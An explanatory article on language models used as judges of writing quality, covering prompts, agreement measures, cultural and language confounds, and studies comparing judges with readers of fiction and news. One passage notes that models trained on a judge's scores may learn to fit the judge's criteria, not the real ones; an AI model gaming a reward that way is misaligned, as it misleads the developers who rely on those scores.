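# Language models as judges of text quality, and how far their judgements hold across cultures

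## How a language model grades text, and how its grades are checked

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as produce it. Someone gives the model an essay, a news story or another chatbot's answer, with instructions on what to look for, and the model returns a score or picks the better of two texts. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", a term from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A model used this way, called the judge, costs far less than a group of human readers and works much faster, which is why it has replaced them in many places. But readers differ over what good writing is, so a judge's grades may match the views of one group and not those of another.

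### What goes in and what comes out

A judge works from a prompt, which holds an instruction, usually a rubric (written criteria, often with a description of what each score means), and the text or texts to grade. For a news article, a short prompt might run:

> Read the news article below and rate how well it is organised, from 1 to 5.
> 5: the main event comes first and every paragraph adds to it.
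> 3: a reader can follow the story, but some paragraphs repeat others or come in the wrong order.
> 1: a reader cannot tell what happened.
> Explain your rating in two sentences, then write the number on its own line.
> Article: [full text]

The reply is two sentences and a number. Without the request for an explanation, the number comes alone.

Many judges add further steps to this. In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the researchers described the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and had the model write the steps a grader should follow. They then put all three into a prompt with a news article and a summary of it, and asked for a score. The raw scores were crude because the model nearly always gave whole numbers and, on some tasks, gave one number, such as 3, far more often than the others. The researchers therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting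 each by the probability the model assigned to it: score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ. In their example, the article is about Paul Merson's row with the footballer Andros Townsend, who came on as a late substitute. The summary, which wrongly says that Merson came on, gets 2.59 for coherence, although its main fault is the factual error, which the coherence criterion does not cover.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists common faults in the rubrics that judges use: missing criteria, criteria that mix several qualities, criteria that reward the wrong thing, and near-duplicate criteria, which in effect count one quality twice.

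In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) express judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate texts and R is the result. Judging is pointwise with one text, pairwise with two and listwise with more than two. The result can be a score for each text, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

Twenty stories need 20 pointwise gradings but 190 pairwise comparisons, or 380 if the researcher shows each pair in both orders. Researchers often do this because some judges favour a text because of its position in the prompt. Pointwise scoring scales better, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it can miss small differences between two texts, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. They also describe a variant that gives the judge a reference answer, which suits mathematics better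 than short stories.

Reward models also grade text. Developers collect human choices between pairs of outputs and train a model to score the preferred output higher. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, explains that a reward model scores each response separately and the higher score wins, whereas a pairwise judge sees both responses together. A prompted judge also takes its criteria from the prompt, where anyone can read and change them, while a reward model learns its criteria from training data, so changing them generally means retraining it. Some judges combine the two approaches, in that developers tune them on examples of grading but still instruct them with a prompt.

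### From word overlap to GPT-4

For about two decades, researchers who wanted an automatic grade mostly counted matching words. BLEU (2002), built for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), built for summaries, measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a human-written reference text, so a good summary in different words scores badly. BERTScore (2019) compares numerical representations of meaning instead, but still needs the reference.

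Liu and colleagues compared these methods on news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.165 for one version of ROUGE, which counts matching words, and 0.225 for BERTScore. Their own GPT-4 judge scored much higher, at 0.514, without using a reference summary. Its lead over the next best method was small, as a smaller trained evaluator called UniEval scored 0.474.

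The same year, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare six chatbots' answers to the 80 two-part questions of their MT-Bench set, and checked its verdicts against about 3,000 votes by 58 people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The 85% and 81% figures became the standard argument for using language models as judges.

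Leaderboards adopted the method quickly. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of human users. Its offshoot Arena-Hard replaced the voters with a GPT-4 judge, which compared each model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts against those of a fixed baseline model, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Public bodies now have such benchmarks too, including *MÖVE* (2026), which tests models for the German public sector. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Doğruöz and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers that mention language models as judges. Only 33 used a judge in a multilingual setting or on a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training models.

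Developers also use judges to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. If a judge gives the scores, the model learns to write more of whatever the judge rewards. *Autorubric* (2026) used a Gemini model's rubric scores directly as the reward, and the whole run cost about $12. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores as the reward for open-ended writing, with a separate rubric for each request that the writing model sees before it starts. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that models could end up fitting the judge's criteria instead of the real ones, especially if judges favour text like their own.

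### Four ways to measure agreement

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of a reference panel, the people whose ratings serve as the standard. The simplest measure is accuracy, or exact match, which is the share of cases in which the judge and the panel give the same verdict. Accuracy doesn't account for chance agreement, and even two raters who flip coins will agree about half the time.

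Kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two raters each compare the same 100 pairs of stories, each picks story A half the time, and they agree on 70 pairs. By chance, both would pick A in a quarter of the pairs and both would pick B in another quarter, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4, which means their agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. If each had picked A 90% of the time, they would have agreed on 82% of the pairs by chance. This version of kappa, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters.

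Correcting for chance can lower an agreement figure considerably. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of early 2026, on the MT-Bench votes. The judge with the highest kappa matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to chance. With three possible verdicts (A, B or tie) and a chance level of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the accuracy figure leaves out and the kappa figure apparently includes. The 2023 figures show a similar pattern, since GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of about 0.49, and its 85% agreement without them gives 0.70. A figure such as "85% agreement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing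 how ties were treated.

Two other measures are common for scores on a scale. Rank correlation shows how closely the judge's ordering of the texts matches the panel's; Spearman's version runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the panel's, in points on the scale.

A judge can rank articles exactly as a panel does and still get every score wrong. If the panel gives four articles 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the order is identical, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But every score is one point too high, so the mean absolute error is also 1. A second judge that gives every article a 3 has the same mean absolute error, because its errors are 2, 1, 0 and 1, yet its scores don't distinguish the articles at all. The first judge is better for picking the best of the four, and the extra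 point doesn't affect that choice. The extra point does matter if only articles scoring 4 or more are published, because the article the panel gave a 3 would then be published.

This is why *MÖVE* reports separate coefficients for scores and for rankings. It had three judges from different companies grade the same 200 samples. For the scores, it measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but also handles scales. Alpha was 0.68 for the factual correctness of answers to questions and 0.55 for that of summaries; the usual minimum is 0.67. These figures don't involve human raters, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

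### Agreement, consistency, and whose agreement

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when only the order, the wording or the language changes. This is separate from whether it agrees with people, and can be tested without them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing consistency first and comparing a judge with humans only if it passes. That seems the right order, since scores that change with the phrasing of the prompt are not a stable basis for comparison.

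Consistency alone is weak evidence that a judge grades well, since a judge that gives every text a 3 is perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same items, and the most consistent one, a small Qwen model, also had the strongest preference for a particular position in the prompt.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed whether the claim went beyond its evidence, for example by turning a result about one river basin into a result about all basins. Human annotators confirmed the direction of the second kind of change. Seven judges, set to comparable levels of steadiness, kept their verdict after about 94% of the style edits, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. A judge could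 also match many human votes without weighing what the answers say, since a simple program that looked only at the answers' surface form reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

The 58 voters behind the 2023 result were mostly graduate students, and the questions were in English, so the 85% agreement rate doesn't show how often the same judge would agree with retired teachers in Lagos or newspaper readers in Chengdu. Where national panels disagree with each other, no judge can match them all. Doğruöz and colleagues ask researchers to document whom their human raters represent. They also describe a judge of dialogue in five languages whose makers had checked it against human ratings only in English.

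### Language, culture and model origin

Language, culture and model origin are separate variables, even though an article, a reader and a model can all be called Chinese. Language here means the language of the text, and the instructions to the judge may be in another. Culture is the set of values, references and expectations that writers and readers share. Model origin is the country or region of the developer, and it matters only as a rough proxy for the training data and human feedback that went into the model.

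People in Portugal and Brazil both speak Portuguese but answer questions about values differently, so a shared language does not imply a shared culture. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) had models make up survey respondents' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and compared them with real survey data. If learning a language also taught a model its speakers' values, models that were better at the language should have matched those values more closely. This held for Google's Gemma models, but not for OpenAI's models outside English.

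Translation gives another way to separate the effects of language and culture. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) tested models on proverbs in Chinese and English. Replacing machine translation with human translation improved the results, and the study calls that gain the language gap. The results still fell short of the better of the model's results on each language's own proverbs. The study calls this shortfall, which even a perfect translator would not have closed, the culture gap. It was about 6 points for one model and 19 for another.

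In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with both the language of the prompt and the region of the developer. Models from the same country also differed, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on origin as an explanation. None of these three studies asked a model to grade writing, so they show that the variables can have separate effects, but not how much each one affects a model's grades.

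A study can confuse the effect of a model's origin with the effect of the language it is prompted in. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English, and found that the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably. They varied language and origin together because they wanted the combined effect. Measuring each effect separately would also require the Chinese models' answers in English and the American models' answers in Chinese.

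## Comparing judges with human readers of fiction, essays and other writing

GPT-4's 85% agreement with human voters was measured on chatbot answers. A judge and a person can agree more easily when one text is plainly wrong, as some chatbot answers are, than when both are competent short stories. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test called WritingPreferenceBench from pairs of competent texts. On average, 14 prompted judges picked the text that people preferred 53.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

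Several of the model judges perform well above chance, a few perform below it, and nearly all of them make mistakes on the same kinds of writing. The researchers' conclusion that judges cannot reliably assess creative quality is less specific than these results.

### How the test works

Two creative writing instructors drafted short briefs in 51 categories, from eulogies and product manuals to fairy tales and martial-arts fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full requests. One request was for a poem that portrays a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now a storage cabinet, as a guardian of family memories. Twenty language models then answered each request five times, so every text in the test is AI-written. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers because they had bad grammar, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the request.

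Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A 3 meant creative and fit to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 fundamentally flawed. The test included only pairs of answers where at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Each judge saw both texts in a pair and chose one based on creativity, style and emotional resonance.

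The pairs are only loosely matched for correctness and length, although Ying and colleagues describe them as matched. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. Under the scoring guide, texts with awkward word choice, or even in the wrong language, score 1, and at least half of the rejected Chinese texts scored 1 or lower. Many of the Chinese pairs therefore set a creative text against a flawed one, which is an easier choice than between a creative text and one that is merely dull. A judge that favoured long texts or spotted flaws should have done well on these pairs, which makes the low average harder to explain.

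### Which judges beat chance, and on what

A judge guessing at random over 1,200 pairs will score between about 47% and 53% 95% of the time. Over 600 pairs, the range is about 46% to 54%. In English, nine of the 14 judges scored above that range, including ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro at 68.7% (ByteDance staff also worked on the study), Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7% and Claude 4 Opus at 61.0%. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.7% and Doubao-1.5-Pro 62.5%, and three other judges were also above the range, one of them barely. The claim that judges are statistically indistinguishable from chance is at best true of their average, which is close to chance because it combines good judges with bad ones.

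OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. A judge that guessed on 600 pairs would land as far from 50% as the Chinese score less than once in 10,000 tries. The most obvious explanation is that o3 systematically disagrees with the Chinese panel, but the order of the texts in the prompt could also explain the score. Ying and colleagues don't report which text came first. If the preferred text was always in the same position, a judge biased towards the other position would score below 50% regardless of how it assessed the writing. Unusable answers are a less likely cause, because the researchers seem to have dropped them instead of counting them as wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, scored exactly 50.0% on the 25 English poetry pairs, which is possible only if at least one pair was dropped.

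The results by genre help to decide between these explanations. The table shows the average of the 14 judges' scores in each genre. The numbers of pairs are calculated from the percentages and add up to exactly 1,200 and 600.

| Genre | English pairs | Average agreement, English | Chinese pairs | Average agreement, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 242 | 61.7% | 107 | 46.5% |
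| Promotional writing | 227 | 59.6% | 118 | 37.5% |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56.1% | 59 | 61.2% |
| Fiction | 321 | 53.2% | 172 | 65.7% |
| Humour | 205 | 48.9% | 109 | 45.3% |
| Role-playing | 29 | 49.8% | 13 | 46.7% |
| Poetry | 25 | 64.7% | 11 | 55.9% |
| Scripts | 23 | 32.4% | 11 | 62.3% |

All 14 judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, which includes adverts, slogans and speeches, and above 50% on Chinese fiction. For example, o3 scored 28.0% on promotional writing and 50.6% on fiction. A fixed order should have lowered both scores, so it can't be the whole explanation, and the judges probably have different tastes in adverts from the Chinese panel.

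The table also shows that the gap between languages depends on genre. All 14 judges did worse in Chinese on promotional writing, but 13 of them did better in Chinese on fiction. An overall score for each language combines these opposite gaps.

Ying and colleagues read too much into the differences between genres when the genres are small. They describe one reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, against 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, as a catastrophic failure. But 18.2% is two pairs out of eleven, so a single pair changes the score by about nine points. Random guessing would get two or fewer right about one time in 30, and with 21 models and eight genres in two languages, some scores like that are bound to occur. They also state that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language, which can't be true of Chinese poetry. The results on English scripts are more striking, since 13 of 14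 judges scored below half, but all of them judged the same 23 pairs, so their scores aren't independent.

### The 81.8% result

The best result in the study was 81.8%, scored in English by RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, one of seven reward models tested. It scored 73.3% in Chinese. This model and two others write out their reasoning before choosing. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the three averaged about 65% over both languages, although the paper's abstract credits this type with 81.8%. The remaining four reward models output only a score for each text and averaged 52.7%.

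Even the 81.8% needs checking, since the same paper's discussion section gives the best bilingual reward model's score as 62.5%. The English scores of two models from different developers, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are also identical in seven of eight genres, in the average and in the standard deviation. At least one of the two rows is almost certainly wrong, probably because of a copying error. The 52.7% average and the claim that a 27-billion-parameter model does no better than smaller ones both rely partly on these rows.

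Another problem with comparing the judges and reward models is that they don't seem to have been tested on the same Chinese pairs. The judges' scores on promotional writing are consistent with a set of 118 pairs, while the reward models' scores are consistent with a set of 105.

Reasoning before the verdict may not explain the difference, since prompted judges that reason at length, such as o3, did no better than those that don't. The correlation between reasoning ability and agreement was 0.08. A more modest conclusion, if the result holds up, is that one small model trained specifically to judge matched these annotators better than much larger general-purpose models did.

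### What two separate panels can say about culture

The paper's subtitle describes its evaluation as "across cultures". The English panel was four people with native or near-native English, whose nationalities the paper doesn't give, and the Chinese panel was seven native speakers of Mandarin. Neither panel scored the other's texts, and the two sets of texts answered different requests. The instructors kept the English requests free of references to any one English-speaking culture and adapted the Chinese ones to Mandarin writing conventions.

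When a judge scores lower in Chinese, the reason could be the language, the requests, the quality of the Chinese texts, the strictness of seven particular people, or something about Chinese readers in general. A bilingual team checked a sample of pairs to confirm that both panels applied the scale the same way, which helps rule out strictness but not the other explanations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's three-point difference between the languages could easily be due to chance, given the number of pairs. The six-point difference for o3 is probably real, though it is one of 14 such comparisons.

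The study compares judges with two small panels of trained annotators who read different languages. To learn about culture, researchers would need to have both panels read the same texts, translated where necessary, and then check whether the model's judgements match one panel's more often.

### A retest in both orders

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) presented LongJudgeBench, a benchmark that covers several kinds of long text and includes 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. To correct for the effect of order, they showed each pair to the judge twice, swapping the texts, and averaged the two results. They also ran every judge with and without a rubric.

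Their figures for the creative writing pairs are below. A judge that picks the same position in both orders contradicts itself and gets one verdict right and one wrong, so it scores half on that pair. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out those pairs to show how often the judge agrees with people when its verdict is stable. This assumes that the judge always picked one of the two texts.

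| Judge | Agreement, no rubric | Agreement, with rubric | Pairs with contradictory verdicts | Agreement on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
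| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55% |

With 263 pairs, anything up to about 56% could be luck, so five of the eight rows are above chance, though none by much. The average is 57.7%, a little higher than in the original study.

Judges with similar overall scores can behave very differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicts itself on 62% of pairs when the order of the texts is swapped, but on the roughly 100 pairs where it gives the same verdict twice, it agrees with people 72% of the time. A user could therefore run both orders, discard the contradictory verdicts and trust the rest somewhat more. Kimi-K2.6 rarely contradicts itself, yet it agrees with people only 57% of the time when its verdict is stable. Running it in both orders would help very little, because its verdicts are consistent but often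 differ from the panel's.

The original study tested a larger Qwen model, Qwen-3-235B, which scored 46.4% in English and 50.5% in Chinese. It would be surprising if the 32-billion-parameter version were really more than ten points better. The prompt, the order of the texts or the choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference, which is a reason not to treat the scores in either study as fixed properties of a model.

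Rubrics made almost no difference to the judging of creative writing, where average agreement rose from 57.7% to 57.8%. GPT-5.2 gained 4.5 points, and no other judge gained. On one of the benchmark's sets of research reports, rubrics raised average agreement from 54.8% to 70.8%. Rubrics probably helped more with reports because they can list things to check, such as whether a report covers the question asked, while a criterion like "emotional resonance" doesn't explain how to recognise that quality.

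Chen and colleagues don't break down the creative writing results by language, so the retest can't show whether the gaps between English and Chinese are real. Their results also don't apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are newer than GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 and may judge differently.

### Trained writers and general readers choose different texts

So far the panel's choice has counted as the right answer. How reasonable this is depends on how often other readers would make the same choice.

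Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had trained writers and general readers compare the same texts. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief and the same 20 sample excerpts from each author. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. The general readers all had college degrees and were born in the United States or Britain.

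When asked which passage was better written, the trained writers strongly preferred the human ones, choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time. The general readers preferred the AI passages, choosing them about 57% of the time. The paper reports these preferences as odds ratios of 0.13 for trained writers and 1.82 for general readers, where 1 means no preference and anything below 1 favours the human text. The ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they are because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds.

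The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one model per author, and repeated the comparison. Now both groups preferred the AI passages, the trained writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The groups had disagreed in the earlier comparison, when the AI text had the usual marks of AI prose, such as clichés, which bothered the trained writers but didn't seem to bother the general readers.

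Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay readers and examine the reasons people gave. By majority vote on each pair, trained writers chose the human passage in 82.7% of cases and lay readers in 44.0%. Majority voting widens the gap, because if each writer picks the human text 73% of the time, a majority of three will pick it about 83% of the time. With 150 pairs, 44% is too close to half to show a preference, so the evidence that lay readers favour prompted AI text comes from the larger group of 516.

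Lay readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were "so unbearably long", although Wallace was famous for long sentences. The trained writers wrote more, pointed to particular lines, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the passage explained too much. The two groups' criteria overlapped somewhat, though. When one trained writer learned that they had preferred AI passages, they said they had been looking "primarily for just readability".

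General readers also disagreed with each other. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.08 on the prompted passages, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, two general readers picked the same passage about 54% of the time, and two trained writers about 70%. On passages generated after the extra training on the authors' books, kappa rose to 0.67 among the writers but only to 0.12 among the general readers.

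### Two profiles of reader

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether people like AI fiction, possibly because they used different kinds of readers. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In the four sets with plotted results, the AI text won 57.6% of comparisons among business students, 23.0% among literature students, and 13.1% and 2.2% in two groups of literary experts.

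The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model on pairs of stories the reader had rated, using the differences in features to predict which story the reader preferred. The model's weights show which features matter most for predicting that reader's choices. When the researchers grouped readers by these weights alone, without using information about who was an expert, two clusters appeared. One consisted mainly of lay readers, whose choices depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other consisted mainly of experts, whose choices depended more on variety of topics, rhythm and changes of mood.

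This fits the reasons people gave in the experiment with imitated authors, but it's weaker evidence because the two groups read different stories. The business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model. The experts who chose AI text 2.2% of the time were comparing it with stories from *The New Yorker*, which would be hard to beat with any readers. Marco and colleagues therefore can't fully separate the readers' taste from the quality of what they read, whereas Chakrabarty's experiments can because both groups read the same passages.

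### What a judge picks up of expert taste

A judge might still be useful if it could find the particular things that expert readers care about. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction, half from *The New Yorker* and half by language models, and mark which phrases were original and which didn't fit their context. One phrase that didn't fit, written by GPT-5, has a character say blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

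Judges then tried to find the same phrases. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of a judge's picks that the writers had also marked and the share of the writers' phrases that the judge found. A perfect score is 100, but nobody could reach it because the writers didn't fully agree with each other. GPT-5 was much better at finding original phrases, where it scored about 41 against 10 for random picking, than phrases that didn't fit, where it scored about 14 against 2.

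The researchers then tested whether these marks predict which of two whole passages people prefer, using an earlier set of expert choices between human and AI imitations of famous authors. Experts were more likely to choose the passage with more phrases that GPT-5 had marked as original, with an odds ratio of 1.88. The phrases it had marked as not fitting had no relation to their choices.

The pattern was nearly the reverse for ordinary users of a chatbot-comparison site. The marks for originality were only weakly related to their votes (an odds ratio of 1.24, just short of statistical significance), but the marks for misfit predicted which text they rejected. These users and the experts compared different texts, which may explain some of the difference, but the results suggest that GPT-5's judgement of which phrases don't belong is closer to the public's than to a professional writer's.

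### Is there a correct verdict?

A judge that always picked the prompted AI passage in the experiment with imitated authors would agree with the trained writers 27% of the time and with the general readers 57% of the time. This hypothetical judge exaggerates a real tendency, since some judges do favour AI-written stories. It would seem very unreliable when compared with the trained writers, but its agreement with the general readers would be slightly higher than the average judge's score on WritingPreferenceBench. A score well below 50% may therefore mean that a judge's preferences match those of a different group of readers.

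Disagreement within a panel also limits how well any judge can do. If two general readers agree on 54% of pairs, then readers split about 64 to 36 on a typical pair. A judge that always picked the more popular passage would therefore match a given general reader only about 64% of the time. The same calculation gives about 82% for the trained writers. Both figures make the simplifying assumption that readers split in the same ratio on every pair, but they are better benchmarks than 100%. A judge that agrees with individual general readers 60% of the time is close to the limit, while one with the same score against trained writers has a lot of room for improvement.

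These limits don't apply directly to WritingPreferenceBench, because its answers combine several annotators' judgements and it leaves out pairs with close scores, which should make agreement easier. But the rule that two of three annotators must agree is a weaker filter than it seems, because two out of three people always agree on which of two texts is better, leaving ties aside. Ying and colleagues don't report how often a single annotator would match the final answer, so it's hard to say how bad 53.9% is.

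Trained writers agree with each other about quality well beyond chance. General readers hardly agree on individual passages, but as a group they have a definite leaning, which shows up once enough of them vote. This suggests that quality in writing is not purely a matter of taste and that a judge has something to get right. A judge could in principle learn to predict either a trained writer's choice or the share of the public that would prefer each text. These are different tasks, and a judge that gives one verdict per pair can't do both.

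Another response is to treat the experts as the standard. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recommend experts for this kind of work because experts agree with each other more and can explain their judgements. But agreement can also come from shared training. All 28 writers lived in the United States, and nearly all were attending or had completed the same kind of graduate programme, which teaches people what to admire. They may be the right panel for a literary magazine, but a publisher of romance novels would learn more from the general readers, and neither group can represent readers in China.

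The annotators behind WritingPreferenceBench resemble the trained writers more than the public. The researchers selected them for their skill in criticism and trained them on a scale that puts "predictable" below "creative" even when the predictable text is well made. General readers, who tend to reward clarity, might well have reversed some of the annotators' choices. The low agreement in that study is therefore between judges and a particular kind of trained reader, and a judge that fails there could still predict reasonably well what most people would enjoy.

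## Comparing judges with human raters of news

A news article can be well written but false, or true but published by an outlet that half the public distrusts. Studies of "news quality" have variously measured the prose, the truth and the outlet's reputation, and a language model judge needs different information for each. It can assess the prose from the article alone, but to check the truth it usually needs outside evidence, such as a web search. Its knowledge of an outlet's reputation comes from its training data, unless the prompt or a search supplies it.

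### What raters have meant by quality

For *Linguistic Benchmarks of Online News Article Quality* (2016), Arapakis, Peleja and colleagues consulted editors, journalists and computational linguists and drew up a list of 14 aspects of a good online article. Ten raters with backgrounds in journalism, computational linguistics or media monitoring then scored 561 English articles from Yahoo News from 1 to 5 on each aspect and on overall quality. These scores form the News Quality Dataset. The table shows the rank correlation between each aspect and overall quality.

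| Group | Aspects and their correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Completeness 0.70, referencing 0.52, novelty 0.41, descriptiveness of the title 0.37 |
| Readability | Fluency 0.66, conciseness 0.47 |
| Style | Richness of vocabulary 0.63, attractiveness of the title 0.52, formality 0.47 |
| Topic | Popularity 0.41, technicality 0.30 |
| Sentiment | Sentimentality 0.27, subjectivity 0.23, positive or negative tone 0.05 |

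The raters gave higher overall scores to articles that covered their topic fully and read smoothly, and whether the tone was positive or negative made little difference. Some of the correlation between the aspect scores and the overall scores may reflect a general impression of the article, since the same people gave both.

The list of aspects does not include accuracy. The closest is referencing, which measures how much an article draws on outside sources, but an article can cite many sources and still be wrong. Most of the other aspects can be judged from the text, but novelty and popularity also depend on what readers already know and want to read.

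Articles that scored 4 or 5 averaged 718 words, while those that scored 1 or 2 averaged 214, so a judge that simply favoured length would look fairly good on this dataset. A statistical model that used readability formulas, which mostly measure the lengths of words and sentences, predicted overall quality less accurately than guessing the average score every time.

Two people scored each article, one of the ten raters and one of the paper's authors, and their scores were identical 62.1% of the time. Arapakis and colleagues also report that 65.5% were within one point and 96.6% within two. That would make two-point differences nine times as common as one-point differences, which is implausible on a five-point scale. The shares of one-point and two-point differences are probably swapped, in which case 93% of the scores were within a point. The researchers don't correct for chance, although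 many scores would match by chance because more than half of the articles got a 3 for overall quality. They also give exact figures only for all the aspects together, so it's unclear which aspects people agree on most.

### Four criteria from public broadcasters

A later study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, does report agreement for each criterion. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) took 30 articles from a news exchange between European broadcasters and recruited 30 experienced editors to rate them. 27 of the editors took part. Eight models rated the same articles: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, two Mistral models, Command R+, Qwen 2.5 and WizardLM-2.

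| Criterion | What it rewards | Reliability of the editors' average | How the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Expert analysis based on facts | 0.94 | Close to the editors, but sometimes too generous to short or simple articles |
| Cross-border relevance | Stories that matter to a wider European audience | 0.89 | Mostly close, though some models were more generous and others stricter |
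| Diversity | Under-reported communities and new voices | 0.79 | Often lower than the editors |
| Forward-looking | Constructive approaches to common problems | 0.75 | Mixed, with some models consistently lower |

The last column is in words because Mel and Noir give no figures for the agreement between models and editors on each criterion.

Raters added a point for each of five features. For in-depth analysis, these were verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources and broader insights. A judge can find most of these in the text, which may be why the models did best on this criterion. Diversity is harder to judge from one article, because whether a community is under-reported depends on other coverage.

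The reliability figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, describe the average of the whole panel rather than how well two editors agree, and averaging many people makes almost any panel look reliable. If 20 editors contributed to each figure, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.45 for in-depth analysis and only 0.13 for the forward-looking criterion. (The actual number of editors is unclear because Mel and Noir left out those with too many missing scores.) One editor's average score for diversity was 0.2 and another's was 3.2, although they may not have rated all the same articles. A judge that matched the panel's average could therefore still disagree with most of the editors in a newsroom.

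Mel and Noir mention over 4,000 ratings, but 30 editors rating 30 articles on four criteria can produce at most 3,600. Their completion rate of 68.9% implies about 2,500.

Their main evidence that models can stand in for editors is a comparison of top-five lists. They report that the two best models, Qwen and Mistral NeMo, had a 75% overlap with the editors' five best articles. But two lists of five can only overlap by a multiple of 20%. In the published lists, each of these models shared four articles with the editors, or 80%. An average over several lists could be 75%, but the figures for the other six models all match the single published lists, so 75% is probably a mistake.

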